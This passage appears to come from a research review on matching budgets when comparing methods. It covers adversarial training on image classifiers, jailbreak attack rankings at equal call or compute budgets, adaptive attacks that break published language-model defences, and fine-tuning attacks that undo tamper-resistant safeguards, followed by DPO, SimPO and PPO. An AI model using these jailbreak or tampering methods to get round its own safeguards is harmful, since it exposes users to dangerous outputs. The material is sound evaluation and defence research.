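| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES leads plain adversarial training by about 2 points at either weight decay value. Plain adversarial training wins only when it has the higher weight decay and TRADES the lower one, as in the comparison by Rice and colleagues. Early stopping removed one inequality from that comparison but left the difference in weight decay, which happened to favour the baseline. The gaps are small and the results have no error bars, but they suggest that TRADES was a modest improvement after all.

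A weak attack can also understate how much a training shortcut reduces robustness. Pang and colleagues tried using more mildly altered images early in training. In one version, accuracy on ordinary images rose by 4 points. Robust accuracy fell by only 0.4 points under 10-step PGD, but by 2.5 points under the stronger AutoAttack.

### Model size and data on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues fix the perturbation size for each collection of images and run the evaluation themselves, so developers cannot weaken the attack. This matches the attack, but the models still differ in size, training data and training compute. Experiments that varied one thing at a time on CIFAR-10 give a rough idea of how much these differences matter:

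| Change | Gain in robust accuracy | Attack used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network (ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10) | 3.7 points | AutoAttack | Pang and colleagues |
| 500,000 extra images with automatic labels | 6.5 points | 10-step PGD | Rice and colleagues |
| Weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002 | 3.5 points | AutoAttack | Pang and colleagues |
| TRADES instead of plain adversarial training | about 2 points | AutoAttack | Pang and colleagues |

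Of the four changes, the one to the algorithm made the smallest difference. So when a new algorithm reaches the top of the leaderboard with a larger network and more data, its position may be due mostly to the network and data.

The leaderboard's top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 scored 66.6%, 65.9% and 64.6%. The first two used extra images and a very large network. The third was not marked as using extra data, but it had trained on additional synthetic images and used an even deeper network. A small network of the ResNet-18 type later reached 58.5% with 100 million synthetic images. That was about ten points higher than Pang and colleagues' plain ResNet-18, although other parts of the training also differed.

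Croce and colleagues report these differences on the leaderboard, which lists each model's architecture and includes notes on synthetic data and other special features. Readers can therefore look for models of similar size trained on similar data, but few pairs differ only in the algorithm. The ranking is more useful for finding the most robust available model than for learning which training idea works best.

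According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but its leaderboard also lacks a comparison with undefended models. Readers therefore cannot easily see how much accuracy on unaltered images a defence loses. The newest defences lose less than early ones did, but the loss is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

### Limits of a standard attack

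AutoAttack is also still the standard test in research papers, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) traces its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks, which follow advice in a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. A shared test is valuable because if every team had to invent its own attack, differences between attackers would be mixed up with differences between defences.

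Some teams save compute by running a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses 40 steps instead of 100, tests a quarter of the images and leaves out one of the four attacks. The justification is that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps and that every model in the paper faces the same attacks. That may be reasonable for conventional adversarially trained networks, but the ensemble defence in the first table lost half its remaining accuracy between 50 and 250 steps, so a reduced attack could favour defences that merely take longer to break. Its figures also can't be compared with those on the leaderboard.

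Even the full AutoAttack can overestimate one defence's accuracy much more than another's. One version of k-winners-take-all had 52.4% accuracy in its original paper but 18.5% under AutoAttack. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack's Square Attack component with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%, so AutoAttack's figure had been at least 11 points too high. For the top three models of 2021, by contrast, the strongest known attack lowered AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.06 points.

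This case led Croce and colleagues to add a warning to AutoAttack. It appears when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks, since that suggests the gradients are misleading. They also exclude from the leaderboard defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation procedure on each input. They know of no standard attack that works reliably against these defences.

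Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks at all. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test rather than the ultimate attack. A defence's low score under AutoAttack is conclusive because anyone can check the adversarial examples, but a high score is provisional and deserves more trust for a familiar kind of defence than for a new one.

Recent work continues to find exceptions. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES can produce misleading gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and its own balancing setting. It also reports that researchers had overestimated defences that clean each image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying it, because their attacks computed the gradients through the cleaning process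 incorrectly and their tests ran this random process only once per image.

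## Do rankings of language-model attacks and defences hold at equal attack budgets?

Attacks on language models have no common limit like the perturbation size ε, which attacks on image classifiers usually share. An attacker can reword a harmful request in any way, try again after a refusal, use a second language model to write the prompts or, if the target's weights are public, retrain the target. Papers allow different amounts of each, so readers can't safely compare their attack success rates (ASRs). Two studies from 2026 reran well-known attacks with a common measure of budget, which was the number of responses in one study and the amount of computation in the other. Some rankings changed with the budget, and a few held throughout.

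### Success within a fixed number of calls

He and colleagues define ASR at budget B as

ASR@B = requests that succeed within B target calls ÷ all requests.

Refusals count as target calls, as do responses an attack collects in preparation. Testing stops at the first success on each request, so ASR@B never falls as B grows. Plotting ASR@B against B shows how the attack's success rate changes with its budget.

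The study covered 11 attacks, with up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Three use fixed templates written by people. A fourth, BoN, sends random variations of the request until one works. The other seven use a second language model, the attacker model, to write or revise the prompts. The five targets ranged from the small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o.

On Llama 3.1 8B, BoN overtook TAP, which uses an attacker model. With 5 calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests and BoN on 43.5%. With 100 calls, TAP reached 91.5% and BoN 96.0%. BoN's final lead is only nine requests, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps at a single budget. BoN's recovery from a 17-point deficit is a firmer result.

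The table shows average success rates over all five targets, on a separate set of 100 requests, for five of the attacks.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| BoN | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
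| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM came first at every budget against these targets, but the order below it was much less stable. PAIR was last of eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. A paper that gave BoN 100 calls and TAP 10 would report a lead of 33 points for BoN. BoN leads by 7 points when both get 100 calls, and TAP leads by 7 when both get 10.

The averages also combine very different results across targets. At 100 calls, BoN led TAP by 74% to 31% on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but TAP led by 87% to 57% on GPT-4o. BoN improved steadily with more calls but did not overtake TAP on every target.

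Most of the simple attacks did surprisingly well on the set of 200 requests. CodeAttack, which has eight fixed templates, averaged 90.7%, CipherChat, which has five, averaged 88.5%, and BoN averaged 81.3%. Of the seven attacks with an attacker model, only ReNeLLM did better, at 98.7%, and the next best was TAP, at 70.3%. The template attacks made at most eight calls per request while the other attacks could make 100, so CodeAttack and CipherChat's lead can't come from a larger call budget. The third template attack, DeepInception, averaged only 24.1%, the lowest of all 11 attacks.

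Giving attacks the same number of target calls doesn't equalise other budgets, such as the work people put into writing templates. Results can also depend on the choice of attacker model. He and colleagues used a small one, with 7 billion parameters, for all seven attacks that need one. Replacing it with another of about the same size raised the average for an attack called AutoDAN from 27.7% to 49.0%, although most of the others changed by about 5 points or less on the same requests. The experiments don't test whether a much larger attacker model would help the automated attacks more.

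### The same attacks on newer models

He and colleagues also tested four of these attacks on three newer commercial models, with 20 target calls per request. CodeAttack again stopped after its eight templates.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| BoN | 7% | 2% | 12% |

ReNeLLM no longer had a clear lead. It averaged 35.3% over the three models, against 35.0% for TAP, but the ranking depended on the model. TAP was well ahead on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while ReNeLLM was far ahead on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both attacks had 20 calls on every model, so unequal call budgets can't explain the reversals.

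BoN did much worse than before, possibly because of the smaller budget, the newer targets or the change of judge. This experiment used GPT-4o as the judge and counted only the highest score as a success, whereas the earlier one used Llama Guard 4. The choice of judge can matter as much as the number of calls. On the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, TAP scored 60% with 20 calls under GPT-4o and 56% with 100 calls under Llama Guard 4. More calls cannot lower a success rate if everything else stays the same, so the difference must come from the judge or chance.

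A new attack by He and colleagues came first on the three commercial models, averaging 70.3%. They designed it after seeing which of the simple attacks worked best. The other attacks had the same number of target calls, but their designs were fixed before those results existed.

### Compute to 50% risk

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's budget in FLOPs, adding up the compute that the target, the judge and any attacker model use in each attempt. They count the usual two FLOPs per parameter for each token. The gradient-based attack uses much more compute because each step also needs the equivalent of 131 passes through the target, 128 for its candidate strings and three for the gradient.

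They then plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average compute used per request. Their main measure, compute to 50% risk, is the average compute used per request at the smallest number of steps where at least half of the requests succeed. A model with a higher figure takes more compute to break. If an attack never reaches 50%, the figure is infinite.

The experiments used three attacks: the gradient attack, PAIR with its attacker model, and a set of templates chosen at random. Each had at most ten steps per request. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk in trillions of FLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in parentheses.

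| Target | Gradient attack | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The gradient attack needed about 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little.

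The ratios of 20 and 2.8 exaggerate how much more size helped against the gradient attack than against templates. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each gradient step takes up to 14 times as much compute. Most of the 20-fold increase would have appeared even if the attack had needed the same number of steps on both models. For templates, the judge's compute makes the ratio smaller because it doesn't grow with the target. The judge has 8 billion parameters, so it does most of the computation when the target has only 0.5 billion. Success rates after ten steps avoid both problems. Between the smaller and larger models, they fell from 99% to 73% for the gradient attack and from 99% to 94% for templates, so size still helped more against the gradient attack.

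Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. It was harder to break than the original under PAIR, where the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose from 31.3 to 44.8, and slightly harder under templates. Under the gradient attack, it was easier to break at every level of compute. They suggest that the safety training used attacks written in natural language, whereas the gradient attack produces strings unlike ordinary text. Which model is safer therefore depends on the attack, even at equal compute.

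Under PAIR, the ranking also depended on the budget. The original model was more robust at low compute, but the safety-trained model became more robust as compute increased. The single figure for 50% risk doesn't show this crossing or the differences between types of harm. For the safety-trained model under templates, the compute to 50% risk varied about fivefold and was lowest for cybercrime and highest for harassment.

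The gradient attack also ran on a small budget of ten steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 candidates in total. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives this attack's usual settings as 500 steps with 512 queries to the target in each, which is 200 times as many. "Not reached" therefore covers only a small fraction of the usual search, and the original Qwen3-4B might lose its advantage in a full one.

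One ranking did hold for all three attacks, among copies of the open-weight model Tulu 3 that its developers published after each stage of training. The copy trained only to imitate good answers was the most robust. The next stage, DPO, made the model easier to break, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made it easier still. After ten steps, the template attack's success rates against the three copies were 50%, 67% and 90%, in order of training. Under the gradient attack, the last two copies were nearly tied, at 52% and 54%.

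### Calls against FLOPs

Which attack looks more efficient can depend on whether budgets are measured in calls or FLOPs. In tests by He and colleagues, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call to succeed on 60% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, while PAIR needed 13. But to reach that rate, ReNeLLM made an average of 17.5 calls to its attacker model, compared with 7.1 for PAIR. ReNeLLM is better for an attacker who fears detection, but PAIR may be better for one who pays for the attacker model.

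Results from Ehghaghi and colleagues show a similar conflict. Against Qwen3-4B, PAIR was stronger at an equal number of steps, succeeding on 98% of requests within ten steps compared with 86% for templates. But templates reached 50% success with about a third less compute, because they don't use an attacker model.

He and colleagues object that a FLOP total adds together resources that an attacker cannot exchange for one another. An attacker whose account has been suspended can't use spare computing power to get more calls from that provider. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOPs at least put gradient steps, attacker models and judges on one scale, and that anyone who knows the hardware can convert them into time, energy or money. Both teams acknowledge gaps, since counting target calls leaves out the length and price of each response, and counting FLOPs leaves out memory limits and how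 well the work can run in parallel.

Neither target calls nor total FLOPs are enough on their own to describe the budget of an attack prepared on one model and used on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the gradient attack on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and sent the results to Qwen3-8B, which complied with 15% of requests within ten steps. Nearly all of the search took place on the small model, so a count of calls to Qwen3-8B would miss it. A FLOP total would include the search but wouldn't show how little of the attack the larger model's provider could observe. The sensible solution is to report target calls and attacker-side compute separately, and He and colleagues already come close by listing attacker calls alongside target calls.

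### Limits on how natural the text looks

Some attacks produce gibberish that a simple filter could block, while others produce fluent sentences. An attack usually does better when it may use stranger text, so fluency is a budget in the wider sense, like sparsity for a sparse autoencoder. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) held five attacks to the same fluency limit. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text and rejected any prompt containing a passage with too many rare pairs. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

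They then adapted each attack to work within the limit, trying several versions and reporting the best. The table gives average success rates on ten open-weight models. PRS is a random search, GCG is the gradient attack, and the other three were designed to produce more fluent text.

| Attack | Without the limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
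| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The ranking stayed the same. If Boreiko and colleagues had imposed the limit without adapting the attacks, the fluent attacks would have appeared to win, because the filter blocks the original versions of PRS and GCG almost completely. An equal limit can thus create a false reversal if only some of the methods are suited to it.

PRS may have benefited from extra effort, since Boreiko and colleagues improved their adaptation of it after talking with the attack's developers. This is very unlikely to explain a 58-point lead, especially as PRS was also far ahead without the limit. Boreiko and colleagues didn't match compute, because each attack kept its own stopping rule, but they reported total FLOPs, and PRS did best on that measure too.

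Success rates for the same attack and target can differ greatly between studies. PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B in the study by Boreiko and colleagues, without the fluency limit, and on 79.5% in the tests by He and colleagues, which allowed up to 100 calls. Boreiko and colleagues placed safety instructions before every request and used a different judge and attacker model. The two rates alone don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

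### Keeping each paper's own settings

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, deliberately left budgets unequal. They used AI agents to turn papers about attacks into working code and reproduced 30 attacks, with an average gap of 5.7 points between their success rates and the published ones. They then ran all 30 on ten models with the same requests and judge. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper because, they explain, a common limit on queries or tokens might force an attack to run in a way its designers never intended.

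This is a good reason when the aim is to check published results. An attack designed to improve over 50 attempts may look useless after five, and failing to match its published score at that point would be weak evidence about whether the reproduction was faithful. The reason is weaker when the aim is to rank attacks by efficiency. Fang and colleagues partly make up for this by plotting success against the average number of tokens used per request. PAIR had a high success rate but used many tokens, while ReNeLLM was competitive with far fewer.

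Some comparisons are informative despite the attacks' unequal settings. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's responses averaged 71.5%, while attacks that simply try many variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with the first group averaging 26.8% and the second 50.9%. The unequal settings are a poor explanation for this reversal, since each attack kept its own settings across both models. They might still explain the gap on either model alone.

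*Jailbreak Foundry* also measures the effect of a budget that papers seldom report, the quality of the code for a competing method. Fang and colleagues reproduced each of five attacks twice, once from its paper alone and once with the original code as a guide. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and for one attack the difference was nearly 49 points. They chose these attacks partly because their scores had improved most in the main test, so the gap is probably larger than usual. Even so, a team that rebuilds a rival's attack from its written description may beat a much weaker version of it without realising.

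### Defences that faced weak attacks

The studies so far mostly compare attacks or models. *The Attacker Moves Second* instead re-examined 12 defences against harmful requests or hidden instructions. These defences add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter the text, or run a secret check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

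The researchers, several of whom had earlier broken image-classifier defences, chose the attack most likely to work on each defence and gave it plenty of compute. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences. The rate rose from 2% to 96% against one defence that trains the model on known attacks, and from as little as 1% to over 95% against two that rely on added instructions. The original figures were low because nobody had adapted the attacks to the defence, as had also happened with image classifiers.

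These results don't rank the 12 defences. The tests followed each defence's original procedure, with different requests and definitions of success, and the paper says that the numbers are not necessarily comparable. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against one filter and more than 90% of the time against three others, which suggests that the first is somewhat stronger. But the results don't show whether it would still be ahead with a smaller or larger search.

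The researchers also say that they tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be broken, even if the budgets aren't matched. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in a day isn't secure. Ehghaghi and colleagues would still want to know how much computing the attack needs, because a defence that takes a day of computing to break may deter some people.

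An online competition with more than 500 participants produced further attacks. Together, the participants broke every test in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. The search therefore missed real weaknesses, but this doesn't show that a person is a more efficient attacker than the program, because the paper compares the combined successes of a crowd with one automated method.

### Fine-tuning as an attack budget

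Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. A few steps of fine-tuning can undo ordinary safety training. The attacker's budget here consists of training steps, data, separate runs and the effort of finding good settings.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a defence called TAR. It starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as one that disrupts the model's knowledge about biological weapons. In each round of further training, TAR simulates several fine-tuning attacks and measures how well they work. It then changes the original weights so that the same attacks would work less well. The training minimises

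λ₁ × average loss after a simulated attack + λ₂ × loss on ordinary material,

where the first loss is low if the attack has failed to restore the dangerous knowledge, the second is low if the model is still useful, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker has only enough compute for about 500 steps of fine-tuning and is unwilling to use a large fraction of the compute needed to train a model from scratch. They tested the safeguard TAR against up to 26 attacks with different learning rates, optimizers and batch sizes. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores 25%. On average, TAR resisted the attacks far better than 12 other safeguards.

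An average may be the wrong summary for a defence of this kind. An attacker with access to the weights can try all 26 configurations and keep the most successful result. The expected best of n trials applies here as it does to tuning, but the extra trials help the attacker. A safeguard that withstands 25 attacks and fails against one has a good average but offers little protection against someone who can run all 26.

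In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two defences, TAR and the earlier RepNoise. RepNoise had reportedly still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. For RepNoise, they used the original weights, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples, which the original code had kept in a fixed order. They ran the attack five times with different random orders. Changing the order alone could make either defence fail, so a few extra runs can matter a lot even when the attacker uses no more steps per run.

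Other small changes weakened the defences, including different fine-tuning software, different training settings and a different prompt format in the final test. For TAR, Qi and colleagues list four of the original attack settings and two new ones, all six with 1,000 steps and the same peak learning rate. The new settings raise the learning rate gradually and then lower it, and one uses data that TAR was never meant to make the model forget. According to Qi and colleagues, an earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

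The number of steps is an incomplete measure of the attack budget, even for a single run. One of the original settings processes 32 examples per step and another processes 64, so 1,000 steps cover 32,000 examples in the first and 64,000 in the second. A claim about steps should therefore include the number of runs and either the total number of tokens or at least the batch size and the length of the examples.

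Qi and colleagues want developers of safeguards to limit their claims in the way that ratings for safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not mean that the safe is unbreakable, and a buyer can compare the safe with one rated for longer. Qi and colleagues also accept that TAR and RepNoise may still make some attacks harder.

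*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies its safeguard earlier, by filtering the pretraining data. If the filter works, an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned, rather than recover knowledge that a later safeguard suppressed. The amount of relevant text the attacker has then matters as well as the number of steps, so a comparison with TAR at equal steps but unequal data would be hard to interpret.

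A comparison that gives fine-tuning attacks equal budgets can still omit the attack that needs the least compute. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested safeguards of this kind with methods that need no training, and concluded that the safeguards improve safety but leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place. An attacker would probably try these training-free methods first, so a safeguard's resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps may not matter much in practice.

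Researchers have yet to agree on a standard test of resistance to tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a reproducibility crisis in the field, because papers use different attacks, assume different attackers and measure success differently. It applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including versions with added defences. This gives tampering research a common set of attacks, roughly as AutoAttack did for image classifiers. The benchmark shares AutoAttack's weakness, since a new defence may resist all nine attacks but fail against one designed to defeat it.

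## Do newer preference-training algorithms win when all are tuned equally?

Researchers have published dozens of preference-training algorithms since DPO appeared in 2023, and most of the papers report an improvement over DPO. Studies that compared several algorithms under the same conditions support few of these claims, and they disagree about whether DPO beats the older PPO. None of these studies tuned every algorithm equally well, so their rankings also need checking.

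### How PPO, DPO and SimPO work

All three algorithms start from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. RLHF with PPO works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the preference pairs by minimising −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)). Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between two scores into a probability.
2. Let the language model write new answers. Score each one with the reward model and subtract β × log(P/P₀), where P is the probability the model now gives the answer and P₀ is the starting model's probability. Averaged over many answers, this penalty is β times the KL divergence.
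3. Subtract the result that another network, the critic, predicted. The difference is the advantage A, which is positive if the answer did better than expected.
4. Update the model by minimising −min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A), where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With c at its common value of 0.2, the model gains nothing by moving a token's probability more than 20% in the favoured direction.

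Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times. Anyone using PPO must choose β, the learning rate, the batch size, the critic's learning rate and several other settings.

DPO needs no reward model, no critic and no new answers. In theory, the model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has P proportional to P₀ × e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β × log(P/P₀), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given question. Putting this into the reward model's loss cancels the constant and leaves

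DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(P/P₀) of the better answer − log(P/P₀) of the worse answer]).

At the start of training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. To lower the loss to 0.31, the bracket must reach 10 if β is 0.1, or 100 if β is 0.01. Training with a small β therefore moves the model much further from its starting point.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the starting model from the loss as well:

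SimPO loss = −log σ(β × [average log P per token of the better answer − average log P per token of the worse answer] − γ).

Averaging over tokens discourages the model from simply writing longer answers. The new setting γ is a target margin, and the loss pushes the better answer to lead by more than γ/β per token. Training took about 20% less time than with a standard version of DPO because there was no starting model to run.

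The learning rate sets the size of each update in all three algorithms. It matters particularly for SimPO, because nothing in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from that starting point stayed fairly small anyway, which they put down partly to low learning rates.

### The search behind SimPO's lead

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other algorithms in four set-ups. Two started with base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which the team first trained to follow instructions, and two started with the developers' own instruction-following versions. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

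The team tuned every method themselves, warning that earlier papers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. They tried the same four learning rates for each method, combined with a grid of the method's own settings. DPO's grid had three values of β, for 4 × 3 = 12 combinations. SimPO's had two values of β and six of γ, for 4 × 2 × 6 = 48. The table also includes two other methods with large grids: R-DPO, which is DPO with a length penalty, and SLiC-HF, an older ranking method.

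| Method | Combinations | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12 | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| R-DPO | 48 | 17.4% | 27.3% | 17.6% | 41.1% |
| SLiC-HF | 64 | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| SimPO | 48 | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO was tuned over 48 hyperparameter combinations, four times as many as DPO, but this doesn't show that its lead was false. R-DPO also had 48 combinations, and SimPO beat it by 3.6 to 4.8 points. SLiC-HF had even more and came last of the four methods in every setting.

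The size of SimPO's lead over DPO also suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. Under the assumptions of the earlier expected-maximum example, going from 12 trials to 48 raises the best score by about 0.6 standard deviations. For the extra trials alone to produce SimPO's leads of 3.8 to 6.4 points, the standard deviation of scores across settings would have to be 6 to 11 points. Extra trials also add less when they are on a grid than when they are independent.

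Meng and colleagues also ran the two Mistral set-ups with the margin, γ, fixed at zero, which removes the setting that had six values to try. SimPO's lead over DPO shrank from 6.4 points to 1.7 with the base model, and from 5.3 to 4.1 with the instruct model. The scores have a standard deviation of about one point, so a lead of 1.7 is weak evidence of an advantage. Choosing γ well accounted for most of the lead with the base model but little of it with the instruct model. The margin is part of SimPO's design, so the gain may be real, but only people who have the budget to search for a good value will get it.

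For the Llama 3 base model, the team tuned the randomness of the generated answers using DPO, then used the same value for every method, which may even have helped DPO.

The ranges a search covers matter as well as the number of combinations it tries. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) searched wider ranges on versions of the same two models. For Mistral 7B, it selected a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for both DPO and SimPO, twice the highest value that Meng and colleagues had tried. For SimPO, it selected a β of 1 on both models, while Meng and colleagues had tried only 2.0 and 2.5. Either method might have gained from wider ranges in the original comparison, but the training data differed, so these results don't prove it.

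SimPO's advantage was also mostly limited to chat. On six tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics, its average was within 0.7 points of DPO's in all four set-ups and slightly lower in three. This fits the result from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where DPO led SimPO by one point on similar tests.

### DPO and SimPO at their best settings

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) found almost no difference between the two methods after searching hard for good settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preferences about safety and helpfulness, then tested it on similar questions from another dataset. A reward model not used in training scored the answers. The experiments took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours.

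With both methods at their best settings, SimPO's answers beat DPO's in 51.1% of direct comparisons and lost in 47.5%. SimPO's average reward was 2.7% higher, and its answers were 23% shorter. This search was also unequal. At each learning rate and training length, it covered five values of β for DPO and 24 pairs of β and γ for SimPO. The larger grid may have inflated SimPO's lead, so it can hardly explain why the lead was so small.

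The methods differed more when their settings were not the best. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared the run at the 75th percentile of each method's results, DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons against SimPO. SimPO also had the better average over all settings, partly because many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model. Ahrabian and colleagues also introduced LN-DPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length. It had a better average than standard DPO, and they recommend it over SimPO in some situations because its loss still ties the trained model to the starting model.

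An average over settings doesn't rise just because a method has more trials, so it usefully complements the best score, but it does depend on the ranges tested. DPO's values of β covered a 50-fold range, from 0.01 to 0.5, while SimPO's ran from 1.0 to 2.5, around values that Meng and colleagues had already found to work. Some of SimPO's apparent reliability may therefore come from a better-chosen grid.

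The near tie doesn't refute the original result, because the model, data and judge all differed. But it is hard to reconcile with *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, which still stated in January 2026 that SimPO "consistently outperforms DPO" and recommended it as the default for most users.

### PPO against DPO

The dispute over PPO is harder to resolve because PPO has many settings and a bad choice can ruin its performance. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO had done poorly in academic comparisons because it was poorly tuned, and that DPO has a weakness of its own.

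Their example of the weakness has three possible answers to a question. The starting model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer's probability is zero, even if the model then gives the third answer, which nobody rated, 90% of the time. PPO can't produce that model because its KL penalty would be infinite. Real language models give almost every answer some small probability, so the example shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

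Xu and colleagues then looked for what makes PPO work. The table shows how many introductory programming problems a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above. Iterated DPO trains on pairs of the model's own attempts, graded by running test cases.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6% |
| Iterated DPO | 34.2% |
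| PPO with batches of 64 answers | 18.0% |
| Advantages rescaled within each batch | 38.1% |
| Larger batches | 42.3% |
| Reference model that slowly follows the trained one | 44.4% |

Iterated DPO would have beaten the first version of PPO by 16 points, but it lost to the last version by 10. Tuning only PPO reversed the result, which shows how much better a new algorithm could look against a carelessly run PPO baseline.

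Tuning mattered much less for chat. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, the first version of PPO already scored 0.706 on a separate reward model, against 0.611 for DPO, and the three changes together added only 0.012. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 questions, it preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times and called the rest ties. A gap that small could be due to chance, although human raters gave a similar result, 45 to 29.

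The budgets in this study favoured PPO. Xu and colleagues used one learning rate for DPO and searched only over batch sizes in the main experiments. They trained DPO for two passes through the chat data and PPO for five. On programming, they trained DPO for one pass and PPO for 16. They explain that DPO had already deteriorated after one pass on programming, so more training at those settings would probably not have helped it. Varying β between 0.05 and 0.2 in side experiments changed DPO's chat score by at most 0.014, far less than PPO's lead. A different learning rate might have helped more, but they don't report testing one.

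In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking. They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs and aimed to tune them equally by trying three values for each of three settings. This gave 27 combinations per algorithm on each task, although a few algorithms had only two values for the third setting. A larger model then judged how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's on 200 prompts. The table includes REINFORCE, an older algorithm that raises the probability of answers with a high reward, and GRPO, which judges each answer against the average of several answers to the same question, neither of which needs a critic.

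| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless chat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
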